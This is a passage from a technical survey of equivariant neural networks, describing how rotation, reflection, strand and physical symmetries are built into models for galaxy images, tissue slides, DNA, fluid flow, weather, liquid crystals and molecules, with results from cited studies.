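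In astronomy, the steerable networks tested so far mostly use a finite set of rotation angles. *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, by Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023), left out continuous rotations because the special functions they require made it impossible to build an otherwise identical ordinary network. *ERGO-ML* (2026), which infers the histories of galaxies from survey images, used reflections and rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and found no additional benefit from larger groups.

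### Where the symmetry stops being exact

The proofs assume an infinite grid and an output at every position, but most image networks shrink their maps by keeping only every second value. In the one-dimensional example, this leaves 0 3 −1 0 for the original signal and 0 2 −4 0 for the signal shifted by one place, which are not shifted versions of each other. Shifting the signal by two places gives 0 0 3 −1, which is the first result moved one place along. The shrunken map is therefore equivariant only under shifts by an even number of places.

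Borders cause a second error. Shifting the signal three places to the right gives 0 0 0 0 2 3 −4 and pushes the last −1 off the end. Rotations that move pixels to points between grid positions cause a third error. Turning a 3 × 3 patch by 45 degrees moves its corner pixels to points on the axes 1.41 pixels from the centre, where there are no pixels, so software has to interpolate.

Small implementation choices can break a network's symmetry even under quarter turns, which fit the pixel grid. Scaife and Porter (2021), in *Fanaroff-Riley classification of radio galaxies using group-equivariant convolutional neural networks*, built the first group-equivariant networks for radio galaxies. Ortega (2026), in *When Does an E(2)-Steerable CNN Guarantee Invariant Galaxy Classification?*, audited their released code. (E(2) is the group of all shifts, rotations and reflections of the plane.) The code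 adds one pixel to the width and height of each 150-pixel image before the first layer, so the map that the network later shrinks is 148 pixels wide instead of 147.

For example, in a row of five pixels numbered 0 to 4, the network keeps 0, 2 and 4, and a reflection maps these pixels onto one another. In a row of six it also keeps 0, 2 and 4, but a reflection maps them to 5, 3 and 1, which the network discards. After the first shrinking step, Ortega measured a relative error of 24.9% with the extra pixel and about one part in ten million without it, which is rounding error.

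### Galaxies

Radio galaxies fall into two main classes, by whether their brightest emission lies nearer the centre or the outer edges. The class doesn't depend on how the galaxy is turned on the sky. Scaife and Porter found that sharing filters across rotations modestly improved classification and made the model's confidence vary less as the image turned. A group of 16 rotations and their reflections gave the best classification result.

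Ortega retrained networks of this design on 833 galaxies, holding out each fifth in turn for testing, and kept the images at 150 pixels so that the convolutions were exactly equivariant under quarter turns and reflections. The predicted class of about one galaxy in ten still changed under these transformations because of the network's last stage, where a fully connected layer gives each position in the convolutions' 36 × 36 grid of features its own weights. This stage has 2.5 million weights, compared with 8,514 in the convolutions. The table compares it with alternatives that don't depend on orientation.

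| How the network reads the final grid | Accuracy | Galaxies that change class | Accuracy with the galaxy 12 pixels off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for every position | 92.2% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| One average over the whole grid | 87.0% | 0% | 86.9% |
| Averages over six rings around the image centre | 90.3% | 0% | 72.2% |
| Averages over six smooth rings around the centre of the emission | 89.7% | 0% | 89.9% |

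A single average discards the distance of the emission from the centre, which separates the two classes. Averaging over rings keeps that distance, but the rings must be centred on the galaxy even when it is not in the middle of the image. Networks that never changed class under quarter turns still did so for 4.7% to 8.0% of galaxies when Ortega also tested turns of 22.5 degrees, which need interpolation and are not in this group.

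Ortega also compared the rotation-sharing network with an ordinary convolutional one that had the same kind of last stage, using a shorter training schedule. The ordinary network classified 91.8% of galaxies correctly and the rotation-sharing one 90.9%, a difference of eight galaxies. The class changed for 13.3% of galaxies in the ordinary network and 9.8% in the rotation-sharing one. The theory in the previous section predicts a large gain from so few examples, but here the symmetry constrained less than 1% of the weights.

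Pandya and colleagues found a much larger gap on visible-light images of 17,736 galaxies in ten classes. They held out a fifth of the galaxies for testing and trained all their networks on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the training images. A network sharing filters across 16 rotations and reflections reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the ordinary network. When they added noise amounting to half of each image's total signal, the accuracies fell to 89.7% and 66.4%.

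Not all of this gap comes from symmetry. A version built with the same software for the group whose only member is "do nothing" also beat the ordinary network. That group imposes no constraint on rotation, so this advantage must come from other differences, such as how the software constructs its filters. Accuracy generally rose with the size of the group, which is better evidence that rotation mattered. Under the heaviest noise that pattern disappeared, and the best network used only quarter turns and reflections.

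Researchers in this field were exploiting rotation before group convolutions were introduced. In *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction*, Dieleman, Willett and Dambre (2015) trained a network to reproduce online volunteers' answers to questions about galaxy images. Where the volunteers largely agreed, the network matched them more than 99% of the time on most questions.

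### Tissue slides and photographs

Microscope slides of tissue have no natural "up", so they should suit group convolutions well. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) used nine image datasets with 3,300 to 262,000 training images each. One of them, PCam, contains tissue slides, and the task is to detect cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. They modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to share filters across quarter turns, which cut its weights from 50 million to 8 million. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of these datasets. "Pre-trained" networks had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection.

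| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary | Ordinary, with quarter-turned copies | Shared rotations | Ordinary, pre-trained | Shared rotations, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 3,300 | 56.1 | 47.0 | 71.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 45,000 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Food | 68,000 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
| Tissue slides | 262,000 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

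Sharing weights across rotations raised accuracy by an average of 10.3 percentage points over the nine datasets when networks were trained from scratch. The gain shrank by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. After pre-training, the ordinary network was more accurate by an average of 2.8 points.

The gain on PCam, the tissue dataset, was only 1.85 points, the smallest of the nine with these networks. PCam is the largest dataset, and the ordinary network had already trained on horizontally and vertically flipped slides, which when combined give a half turn. When Hölzl and colleagues applied both networks to slides from other hospitals, the one that shares weights across rotations scored 2.25 points higher. Two transformer networks, which use attention as well as convolution, differed by only 0.18 points on PCam.

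The largest gain, 27.9 points, came on photographs of aircraft, which had the strongest preferred orientation of any dataset. Across the nine datasets, the symmetry of the images did not predict the gain. The best network kept the four orientations separate up to its last layer, so it was equivariant inside but its answers could still depend on orientation. Only 69% of its predictions stayed the same under quarter turns, against 66% for the ordinary network and 90% for the one trained on rotated copies. A version with exactly invariant answers was 5 points less accurate on average. The gains on photographs therefore can't come from consistent answers across orientations. They more likely come from reusing filters for edges and textures, which occur at many angles even in upright pictures. The gain also depended on network size, falling from 11.8 points to 4.8 with a much smaller ConvNeXt.

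Other studies also found that the advantage shrinks as training data grows. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) found that transformers with built-in rotations and reflections were clearly more accurate than an ordinary transformer when trained on 10% of the images. With all of the images, accuracies were practically the same, and one constrained model was slightly worse. Even with 10% of the images, larger symmetry groups did not always help. The paper suggests that this is because invariant predictions rely mainly on invariant features, which make up a smaller fraction of a network's internal features when the group is larger.

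*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 comparison by Quiroga and colleagues that found no advantage for equivariant convolutional networks in image classification. It also cites a 2022 study in which networks trained with data augmentation could not match equivariant ones at labelling regions of spherical images. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compares constrained and less constrained versions of one group-convolution design on three-dimensional point clouds. The constrained versions did better when their symmetry matched the geometry of the task, and enlarging the less constrained versions did not fully close the gap.

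### The two strands of DNA

DNA has a smaller symmetry group than images, with only two members apart from shifts. A pairs with T and C with G, and the two strands run in opposite directions, so reading the opposite strand reverses the sequence and swaps each letter for its partner. For example, GAT becomes ATC. Doing this twice restores the original sequence.

A network can share weights across the two strands of DNA much as it does across rotations. It stores a sequence as a grid with one row per letter, in the order A, C, G, T, and one column per position. In this order, reversing the rows swaps A with T and C with G. A filter for GAT has its large weights at G in the first column, A in the second and T in the third. Reversing both the rows and the columns turns it into a filter for ATC, which is how GAT reads on the other strand. Each learned filter therefore provides a second one without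 adding weights. Later layers order their feature maps so that the same double reversal works there too.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Reverse-Complement Equivariance for Deep Learning Models*, by Zhou, Shrikumar and Kundaje, compared equivariant networks with an ordinary network trained on both strands of every sequence. The ordinary network was tested with and without averaging its predictions for the two strands after training. The tasks were to detect planted patterns in simulated DNA, to predict whether each of three proteins binds a 1,000-letter stretch, and to predict letter by letter where four other proteins bind. Each result was an average over ten training runs.

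Averaging after training came first or second on every task. Sharing weights between strands was best on two of the three binding proteins and on the longer simulated sequences. On the letter-by-letter tasks it did no better than the augmented network without averaging. On the third binding protein it did worse relative to the augmented network when all the networks trained for longer than in the 2017 study that introduced the method, so a comparison after short training can favour the constrained model.

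Zhou and colleagues proved that the weight-sharing network could represent any solution that averaging found, provided it had twice as many filter channels. The constraint therefore did not exclude the better solutions, but training failed to find them. The weight-sharing networks also did not fit their training data better than their rivals did, as they would have if they were simply overfitting, and the cause remains unclear.

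Language models for DNA learn from many unlabelled genome sequences, and users then adapt them to particular tasks. *Caduceus* (2024) built strand sharing into such a model and also offered a version that averages over the two strands. Other models have to learn the symmetry. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a large DNA model, had not learned the pairing of A with T and C with G. On real genomes, the model's internal representations of the two strands had a similarity score of about 0.88. The paper attributes this to the two strands containing similar mixtures of short letter patterns, which it says hid the failure. The test covers only internal representations, so it doesn't show how often the model's predictions for the two strands would disagree.

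Smaller DNA language models often give different answers for the two strands of the same stretch of DNA. Ma (2025), in *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, adapted three of them to 18 classification tasks, such as finding the stretches of DNA that switch genes on. During this training, each sequence had a 50% chance of being replaced by its reverse complement. The models still gave a different answer for the opposite strand on 4% to 15% of sequences, depending on the model and the type of task.

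Ma then added a penalty for disagreement between the two strands. Compared with augmentation, the penalty raised accuracy, measured by a correlation between predicted and true classes, for all twelve combinations of model and task type, but it reduced disagreements in only six. It also beat averaging in eleven, which seems to contradict the result of Zhou and colleagues. However, Ma averaged the predictions of models that had not trained on both strands, which is a weaker baseline than the one in the earlier benchmark.

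As a control, Ma had the models predict whether a 1,024-letter sequence around the start of a gene came from the plus or the minus strand, a task that lacks the symmetry. The training set had 62,953 sequences. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With a strong penalty for disagreement, the three models' scores fell from 0.905 to 0.893, from 0.781 to 0.704 and from 0.845 to 0.710.

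## Fluid flow, weather and other fields governed by equations

Researchers know the symmetries of a galaxy image or a DNA sequence from how the data arise. For flowing air and water, they can derive the symmetries from the equations of motion. Besides shifts and rotations, these include adding the same velocity everywhere and rescaling length, time and speed together, both of which turn one possible flow into another.

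### Reading symmetries off an equation

Burgers' equation is a one-dimensional simplification of fluid flow:

u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx.

Here u(x, t) is the velocity at position x and time t, subscripts denote derivatives, and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. The term u u_x describes fluid carrying its own velocity along, and ν u_xx smooths out differences in velocity.

Take any solution u and view it from a platform moving at speed c in the negative direction. Every velocity rises by c and the whole pattern drifts at speed c, so the observer sees v(x, t) = u(x − ct, t) + c. The derivatives of v are

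v_t = u_t − c u_x,

v v_x = (u + c) u_x = u u_x + c u_x,

v_xx = u_xx.

The two c u_x terms cancel, leaving v_t + v v_x = u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx = ν v_xx, so the new field is also a solution. Physicists call this change a *Galilean boost*. Without the drift, u(x, t) + c leaves an extra term c u_x and does not solve the equation.

Rescaling works similarly. If v(x, t) = λu(λx, λ²t), each of the three terms in the equation becomes λ³ times its old value, so the equation still holds. With λ = 2, the new pattern is half as wide, moves twice as fast and develops four times as quickly.

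The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe viscous fluids, keep the same form under shifts in space and time, rotations, reflections, a change to a frame moving at constant velocity, and a joint rescaling of length, time and velocity. An ordinary forecasting network trained on one eddy may not generalise to the same eddy carried by a current or shrunk to half its size.

### Forecasting networks that obey these symmetries

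Wang, Walters and Yu (2020), in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, built four kinds of network, each constrained to respect one symmetry in addition to shifts. They handled rotations with the group convolutions described in the previous section. They handled rescaling by applying each filter at seven sizes, from a third to three times the original, and interpolating between grid points.

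Velocity offsets, in which the same vector is added to every velocity, need a different method. Suppose every layer obeys this symmetry and the network applies its activation function σ to each number separately. Then σ(x + c) = σ(x) + c for every c, and setting c = −x gives σ(x) = x + σ(0). The activation only adds a constant, so the whole network is a linear map plus a constant, which cannot describe turbulence. Wang and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average velocity of each small patch, applying the filter and activation, and adding the average back. The result obeys the symmetry exactly and is still nonlinear. The proof above therefore applies only to networks built from the layers it assumes, although *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) leaves velocity offsets out of its study on the grounds that only linear maps plus a constant can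 obey the symmetry exactly.

They handled changes in the size of the velocities similarly, dividing each patch by its range and then multiplying back. This corresponds to the rescaling symmetry if the grid spacing and time step also change, because the same array multiplied by λ then represents a smaller, faster flow.

The first test used a simulation of convection, in which fluid heated from below rises and turns over. The networks forecast up to ten steps ahead. Constrained and ordinary networks had similar errors on unaltered test flows. The table shows errors, in the study's units, after Wang and colleagues transformed the test flows. The augmented networks trained on three times as many examples, including transformed copies. ResNet and U-net are two common convolutional designs.

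| Change to the test flows | Design | Ordinary | Augmented | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector added to every velocity | ResNet | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Velocities multiplied by a factor | ResNet | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Rotation | U-net | 2.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Length, time and speed rescaled | ResNet | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

When the training flows had also been transformed at random, the constrained ResNets still had 20% to 50% lower error than the ordinary one.

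The first row is weaker evidence about physics than it looks. Wang and colleagues added a vector to the velocities without making the flow pattern drift to match, so the altered flows do not solve the equations. The rotated flows solve them only if gravity is rotated too, because buoyancy acts upwards.

In a second test, the networks were trained on ocean currents from three regions of the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific, then forecast currents on later dates and in a region of the South Pacific absent from training. The test data were not transformed. The constrained networks had lower velocity error than the ordinary ones in both settings. The gap was larger in the *energy spectrum*, which records how much kinetic energy lies in eddies of each size. A blurred forecast can have a modest velocity error and still lose all the small eddies. On later dates, the ordinary U-net had a spectrum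 error of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the rotation-constrained one. Augmentation didn't help, with errors of 0.78 to 0.85. Wang and colleagues suggest that the augmented networks were too small to learn both the symmetry and the dynamics.

No single network in the study obeyed all the symmetries at once, and combining them remained an open problem.

### New solutions without a simulator

Training data for such networks usually come from the slow simulators they are meant to replace. Brandstetter, Welling and Worrall (2022), in *Lie Point Symmetry Data Augmentation for Neural PDE Solvers*, pointed out that symmetries can turn existing solutions into new ones with little extra computation. For most equations of interest, a standard procedure finds every smooth symmetry that acts on each point separately, so researchers don't have to guess which transformations produce valid solutions. The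 method takes a stored solution, applies each symmetry by a random amount, and interpolates the result back onto the grid.

One example is the Korteweg–de Vries equation for waves in shallow water, u_t + u u_x + u_xxx = 0. Its symmetries include shifts in time, shifts in space, boosts and a rescaling. Transforming an existing solution with these symmetries took 0.76 milliseconds. This saves the most time for fast waves, which need smaller time steps to simulate, because one can simulate a slow wave and then boost it.

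Across three equations, augmenting the training data with symmetry-transformed copies lowered test error as much as a training set 4 to 16 times larger would have. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, the factor was 4 to 8 with two networks. Time shifts and boosts accounted for the gain. Space shifts made no difference because both networks already had that symmetry. Rescaling didn't help, possibly because it mostly multiplies the solution by a constant.

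The largest gain came on Burgers' equation, which has an additional symmetry. A change of variable turns it into the heat equation, for which any weighted mixture of two solutions is also a solution. Mixing pairs turns N solutions into roughly N² combinations. Squaring the effective number of examples should double the slope of the learning curve on logarithmic axes, and Brandstetter and colleagues found that the slope nearly doubled.

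These experiments used one-dimensional equations on periodic domains, where whatever leaves at one end returns at the other. Walls generally break the symmetries. The networks also learned the boost symmetry only over roughly the range of speeds used in augmentation. *PACE-FNO* (2026) instead uses canonicalisation, moving each flow to a frame with zero average velocity and centred mass before passing it to the network.

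### Turbulence in a channel

The equations governing a flow between two walls are rotationally symmetric, even though the walls give the flow preferred directions. Rotating the walls, the pressure and the flow together produces another solution. A network that maps one property of the flow to another can therefore respect rotations even when none of its training flows is symmetric.

McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, tested this by training networks to reconstruct a velocity field at four times the input resolution, using data from a detailed simulation of channel flow. Only 24 rotations map a cubic grid exactly onto itself, so the constrained network shared its filters across those 24.

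The network with built-in symmetry had 246,368 weights, against 1,791,238 in the ordinary network. It had lower error than the ordinary network, with or without augmentation, on later times, at a different distance from the wall, and at a Reynolds number five times higher. The Reynolds number measures how strongly a flow's motion dominates its friction, and a higher one brings a wider range of eddy sizes. These tests therefore measure generalisation to new physical conditions, not only to new orientations. The symmetric network's layers carried 384 features instead of 128, and it took about as long to train despite having fewer weights.

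The ordinary networks learned part of the symmetry without being trained on rotated copies of the data, because turbulent eddies point in many directions. Equivariance error was lower for networks trained on data from the middle of the channel, where the flow has less of a preferred direction, and it fell as the training set grew. It was also lower for small eddies than for large ones, which matches Kolmogorov's hypothesis that small-scale turbulence has no preferred direction even when the large-scale flow does. Among the augmented networks, those with lower equivariance error also did better on new flows.

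The same group then ran a tighter comparison of designs on a practical problem. Engineers often simulate only the large eddies and estimate the effect of those smaller than a grid cell. If half the fluid in a cell moves at 1 m/s and half at 3 m/s, the average squared velocity is 5 but the square of the average is 4. The simulation tracks only the average, so it needs a formula, called a *closure*, for the difference, which in three dimensions is a 3 × 3 array of stresses.

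McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, predicted subgrid-scale stresses from the rates at which velocity changes in space. Adding a constant to every velocity (a boost) leaves those rates unchanged, so every network compared was invariant under boosts. They matched the networks by number of weights and trained the unconstrained ones on rotated copies of the data. Some networks used the flow at a single point and others included neighbouring points.

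The constrained network that used neighbouring points had the highest correlation with the true stresses on every generalisation test, with about half the weights of its unconstrained counterpart. It also needed less data. The single-point networks, constrained or not, did no better than a formula from 1979. The advantage of the constraint grew with the size of the neighbourhood, plausibly because a larger neighbourhood contains more arrangements that differ only by a rotation. The comparison covers only the predicted stresses, and accurate stresses do not guarantee an accurate simulation.

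### Liquid crystals

In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules tend to point along a common direction. Physicists summarise the alignment in a flat layer with the *Q-tensor*, which has two independent components: half the average of cos 2θ and half the average of sin 2θ, where θ is the angle of each molecule. The angle is doubled because a rod looks the same after a half turn. If every molecule turns by 30 degrees, the vector formed by the two components turns by 60 degrees.

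Navarro and Wilkinson (2026), in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, trained networks to predict the Q-tensor's components from synthetic images of 250 × 250 pixels. To avoid interpolation, they grouped the pixels into rings and approximated each rotation by moving pixels around their ring. Their networks were equivariant to between 4 and 256 of these rotations, to within rounding error. For each network, they also trained an ordinary one with about the same number of weights, both with and without rotated copies of the training images.

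The table gives the average error over four runs for the first component, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The last two columns are for images with a pattern that was not in the training data, in which the molecules point towards a centre.

| Rotations built in | Constrained | Ordinary | Augmented | Constrained, new pattern | Augmented, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.138 | 0.176 |
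| 16 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.092 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| 64 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| 128 | 0.045 | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| 256 | 0.045 | 0.264 | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.187 |

On images like those in training, the constrained networks did better throughout, and larger symmetry groups generally helped. On the new pattern, the augmented networks did better in some cases, although the results varied a lot between runs.

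Matching the number of weights put the ordinary networks at a disadvantage, because weight sharing gives a constrained layer more units for the same number of weights. The first layer had 100 to 400 units in the constrained networks but only 9 to 33 in the ordinary ones, which had to compress 62,500 pixels into those few values. Wider ordinary networks might have closed some of the gap. The constrained networks also took much longer to train, at 42 to 106 minutes compared with 5 to 34 for the augmented ones.

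### Maps on a sphere

Weather data and maps of the night sky are fields on a sphere. They are usually stored in a flat table with one row per latitude and one column per longitude, which distorts distances. With a spacing of one degree, a cell is about 111 kilometres wide at the equator and 2 kilometres wide at 89 degrees north. A filter that spans three columns therefore covers a much larger area near the equator than near a pole, and a storm changes shape in the table as it moves towards a pole.

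A *spherical convolution* moves a filter around the sphere by rotating it. For a field f, a filter κ and a rotation R, the output is the integral of κ(R⁻¹x)f(x) over all points x on the sphere. Rotating the field rotates the output, which can be shown with the same change of variable used for shifts in the previous section. The output depends on three angles, two for the filter's position and one for the direction it faces. Later layers convolve over all three angles, and a final sum over the filter's direction gives a map on the sphere.

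Software usually computes this with spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Each harmonic has a degree, which sets how fine its pattern is. A rotation mixes only harmonics of the same degree, so a layer can treat each degree separately.

*Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with ordinary convolutional networks on handwritten digits projected onto a sphere. The spherical networks were trained on unrotated digits and the ordinary ones on randomly rotated copies, and all were tested on rotated digits.

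A large enough ordinary network matched a spherical one at identifying the digit, which is an invariant task. The ordinary network had 5 million weights and reached 97.5% accuracy after 26 hours of training, while the spherical one had 150,000 weights and reached 97.6% after 15 hours. On the equivariant task of marking which pixels belong to the digit, ordinary networks scored well below a spherical network with 204,000 weights. Their scores stopped improving at about 240,000 training images and were no better with 1.2 million. Increasing their size from 1 million to 5.5 million weights didn't help either.

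This experiment can't separate the benefit of rotational symmetry from the harm done by the flat table, which distorted the ordinary networks' inputs near the poles. Gerken and colleagues found that these networks did much worse on digits placed there, and they suggest comparing against unconstrained networks adapted to the sphere. On molecules stored in an undistorted three-dimensional grid, Nowara and colleagues found that a network trained with augmentation on 1% of the data learned to remove noise almost equivariantly. Spherical networks were also slow, with a top speed of 15 images per second, compared with 682 for an ordinary network of similar size.

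Full rotational symmetry suits maps of the sky better than weather maps, because the large-scale distribution of matter has no preferred direction. *Learning without relearning physical symmetry* (2026) used a spherical network to estimate the density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clusters. With the same number of training simulations, this network gave tighter and more accurate estimates than the networks it was compared with, but ran more slowly than the flat ones.

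### Weather on a rotating planet

The equations governing the atmosphere have rotational symmetry, but the Earth's spin, its land and sea, and sunlight make the weather depend on location. The spin deflects winds to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern, and the effect weakens towards the equator, so a storm moved from 50 to 20 degrees north would develop differently. Rotating the weather about the polar axis keeps each storm at its latitude but can move it from sea to land or from day to night.

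The choice of training times can remove a symmetry. *PEAR* (2025), a forecasting model that uses a grid of equal-area cells, was trained on one dataset containing only data from midnight in Greenwich. The sun always shines on the same longitudes at that time, so the data contain no example of the same weather with the sun over other longitudes. Samples every two hours include twelve positions of the sun. *PEAR* suggests that the variables that benefited from the more frequent samples are those tied to the daily cycle, unlike the winds.

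Leading models take account of the shape of the Earth without necessarily imposing rotational symmetry. *SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (2025) lists GraphCast and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, as the state of the art at the time. GraphCast passes information through a network of points spread over the sphere, and GenCast generates forecasts from random noise defined on the sphere. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) goes further and builds its layers from spherical convolutions, some computed with spherical harmonics and others directly on the grid.

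A model with spherical layers can still depend on location if it receives the planet's fixed features as extra inputs. If the continents, the sunlight and the axis rotate along with the weather, the forecast should rotate too. *Low-Rank Clebsch–Gordan Coupling for Equivariant Spherical Forecasting* (2026) tests this by rotating both the weather and the conditioning fields supplied with it. A standard spherical design had a clearly visible error, while the proposed model's error was too small to see on the same scale. The real continents don't move, so forecasts of the Earth don't directly use this property. Any gain has to come from the network applying what it learns in one place to another.

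The same study hints at how much of the gain comes from symmetry. It added components to the standard design one at a time and scored one-day forecasts by their correlation with the observed departures from normal weather. The first change, to the network's main layers, raised the correlation from 84.0% to 93.4% and cut the mean squared error from 187.7 to 81.5. Equivariance error fell only from 0.095 to 0.067, so most of that improvement probably came from other properties of the new layers.

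## Networks whose features rotate with the atoms

The atoms of a molecule sit at arbitrary points in space, whereas an image or a weather map has a grid along which a filter can move. Most networks for atoms therefore treat a structure as a graph. Each atom is a node, and an edge joins every pair of atoms closer than a cutoff distance, often 5 or 6 Å.

### Messages between neighbouring atoms

Each atom starts with a list of numbers, its features, which depend only on its chemical element. In every layer an atom receives a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up and uses the sum to update its features. This scheme is *message passing*. In the simple form that Lippmann and Hamprecht give, a layer computes

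new fᵢ = sum over neighbours j of h(fᵢ, fⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ),

where fᵢ stands for the features of atom i, xᵢ for its position, and h for a small network that has the same weights for every pair of atoms. After the last layer, another small network turns each atom's features into that atom's share of the total energy. Each layer carries information one cutoff further, so three layers with a 5 Å cutoff let atoms up to 15 Å apart influence each other.

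This layer already respects two symmetries. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so relabelling the atoms only relabels their features and leaves the energy unchanged. Shifting the whole molecule doesn't change any difference xᵢ − xⱼ. Rotation is harder because h can learn any dependence on the x, y and z components of the difference. A constrained potential must therefore limit how h uses direction.

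### Distances and angles

The simplest restriction on h is to give it only the length of xᵢ − xⱼ. SchNet, an early message-passing potential, does this, so every number inside it is invariant under rotation.

A network whose messages depend only on the distances between atoms gives some different structures the same energy. For example, six identical atoms can form a regular hexagon with sides of 1 Å or two separate equilateral triangles with sides of 1 Å. If the cutoff is 1.5 Å and the triangles are further apart than that, every atom in both structures has exactly two neighbours, each at 1 Å. Every layer therefore gives all the atoms identical features. A longer cutoff would distinguish this pair, because the hexagon also contains distances of 1.73 and 2 Å. But Lysogorskiy and colleagues note that distance-only messages cannot distinguish some other pairs of structures at any cutoff.

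Angles distinguish the hexagon from the triangles, since neighbouring bonds meet at 120 degrees in the hexagon and 60 degrees in the triangles. The network DimeNet adds the angle between bonds to its messages, and GemNet also adds the dihedral angle, the twist along a chain of four atoms. These angles are invariant too, so the predicted energy still obeys the symmetry exactly. An atom with 30 neighbours has 435 pairs of neighbours and 4,060 triples, and Batatia, Kovács and colleagues (2022), in *MACE*, identify the computation needed to sum over them explicitly as the main limit on such models.

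### Vectors

Networks can also carry vectors that rotate with the molecule. Multiplying such a vector by a number that doesn't depend on orientation, or adding two such vectors, gives another vector that rotates with the molecule. The dot product of two such vectors is a number that doesn't depend on orientation.

EGNN, which Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling introduced in 2021, uses the atom's own position as its vector. Each layer computes a message from the features and the distance, then moves the atom:

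new xᵢ = xᵢ + sum over j of cᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where the network computes the number cᵢⱼ from the message. Rotating the molecule rotates every difference and leaves every cᵢⱼ unchanged, so the new positions rotate as well.

This is enough to distinguish the hexagon from the triangles. All the messages in the first layer are equal, so cᵢⱼ is the same everywhere. Suppose it is 0.1. At each corner of the hexagon, the two differences add up to a vector of length 1 that points outwards. Moving each atom by a tenth of that vector lengthens the sides from 1 Å to 1.1 Å. In the triangles, the sum has length 1.73 and the sides grow to 1.3 Å. The next layer therefore computes different messages for the two structures.

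The dot product of each summed vector with itself also separates them. It equals 2 + 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the bonds, which gives 1 for the hexagon and 3 for the triangle. The network gets the angle by adding two vectors, without a loop over pairs of neighbours. PaiNN, which gives each atom separate vector features instead of moving it, relies on operations like these. *Machine learning and data-driven methods in computational surface and interface science* describes a comparison by Stark and colleagues, who modelled hydrogen molecules splitting on copper. PaiNN was more accurate than SchNet, gave smoother energies and needed fewer training points.

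Vectors miss some patterns too. If an atom has four equally distant neighbours, the vectors to them add up to zero whether the neighbours form a square or a tetrahedron around it.

### Higher tensor orders

Features with more than three components, which arise from multiplying vectors, can separate these cases. For example, if a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0), multiplying each component of a by each component of b gives nine numbers, which can be rearranged into three parts. The table also shows the parts after a quarter turn about the x axis, which sends (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y) and so changes b to (1, 0, 1).

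| Part | Formula | Before | After the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number (order 0) | a · b | 1 | 1 |
| A vector (order 1) | a × b | (0, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Five components (order 2) | aₓbₓ − a·b/3, a_y b_y − a·b/3, (aₓb_y + a_y bₓ)/2, (aₓb_z + a_z bₓ)/2, (a_y b_z + a_z b_y)/2 | (⅔, −⅓, ½, 0, 0) | (⅔, −⅓, 0, ½, 0) |

The nine products of the components of two vectors a and b can be rearranged into a number (a · b), a vector (a × b) and a set of five components. When the atoms rotate, the number stays the same, the vector turns, and the five components mix only with one another. No information is lost, because the nine products can be recovered from these 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 values. For example, if a and b are unit vectors along x and y, the product aₓb_y is 1, which equals (aₓb_y + a_yb_x)/2, one of the five components (½), plus half the z component of a × b (also ½).

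A feature of *tensor order* l has 2l + 1 components. The product of two features of orders l₁ and l₂ splits into one part for each order from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂. Each component of a part is a weighted sum of products of the original components, and the weights are fixed constants called *Clebsch–Gordan coefficients*. For example, two order-2 features give 25 products, which split into parts with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 components.

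These networks encode bond directions with spherical harmonics, the same wave patterns that the spherical networks use for maps. Evaluating the harmonics of degree l at a bond's direction gives a feature of order l. At order 1, the feature is the direction's x, y and z components, up to a constant factor. At order 2, it has five components, each a combination of squares and products of x, y and z.

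These order-2 features sum to zero over the four neighbours in the tetrahedron. For a square in the x–y plane, the first two components of the sum are each ⅔, so the network can distinguish the two arrangements.

The same machinery handles reflections if the network also records whether each feature changes sign when every position is inverted through a point. For example, the quantity a · (b × c) doesn't change under rotation, but it has opposite signs for a structure and its mirror image, so it can't contribute directly to the energy.

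### NequIP and its learning curves

Batzner and colleagues combined these ideas in NequIP, whose results on a lithium conductor were described earlier. To compute a message, NequIP multiplies a neighbour's features by a filter, which is the product of the spherical harmonics of the bond direction and a function of the bond length, then splits the results into orders. Symmetry fixes how the filter depends on angle, so its learnable weights are all in the function of bond length. NequIP computes the final energy from order-0 features only.

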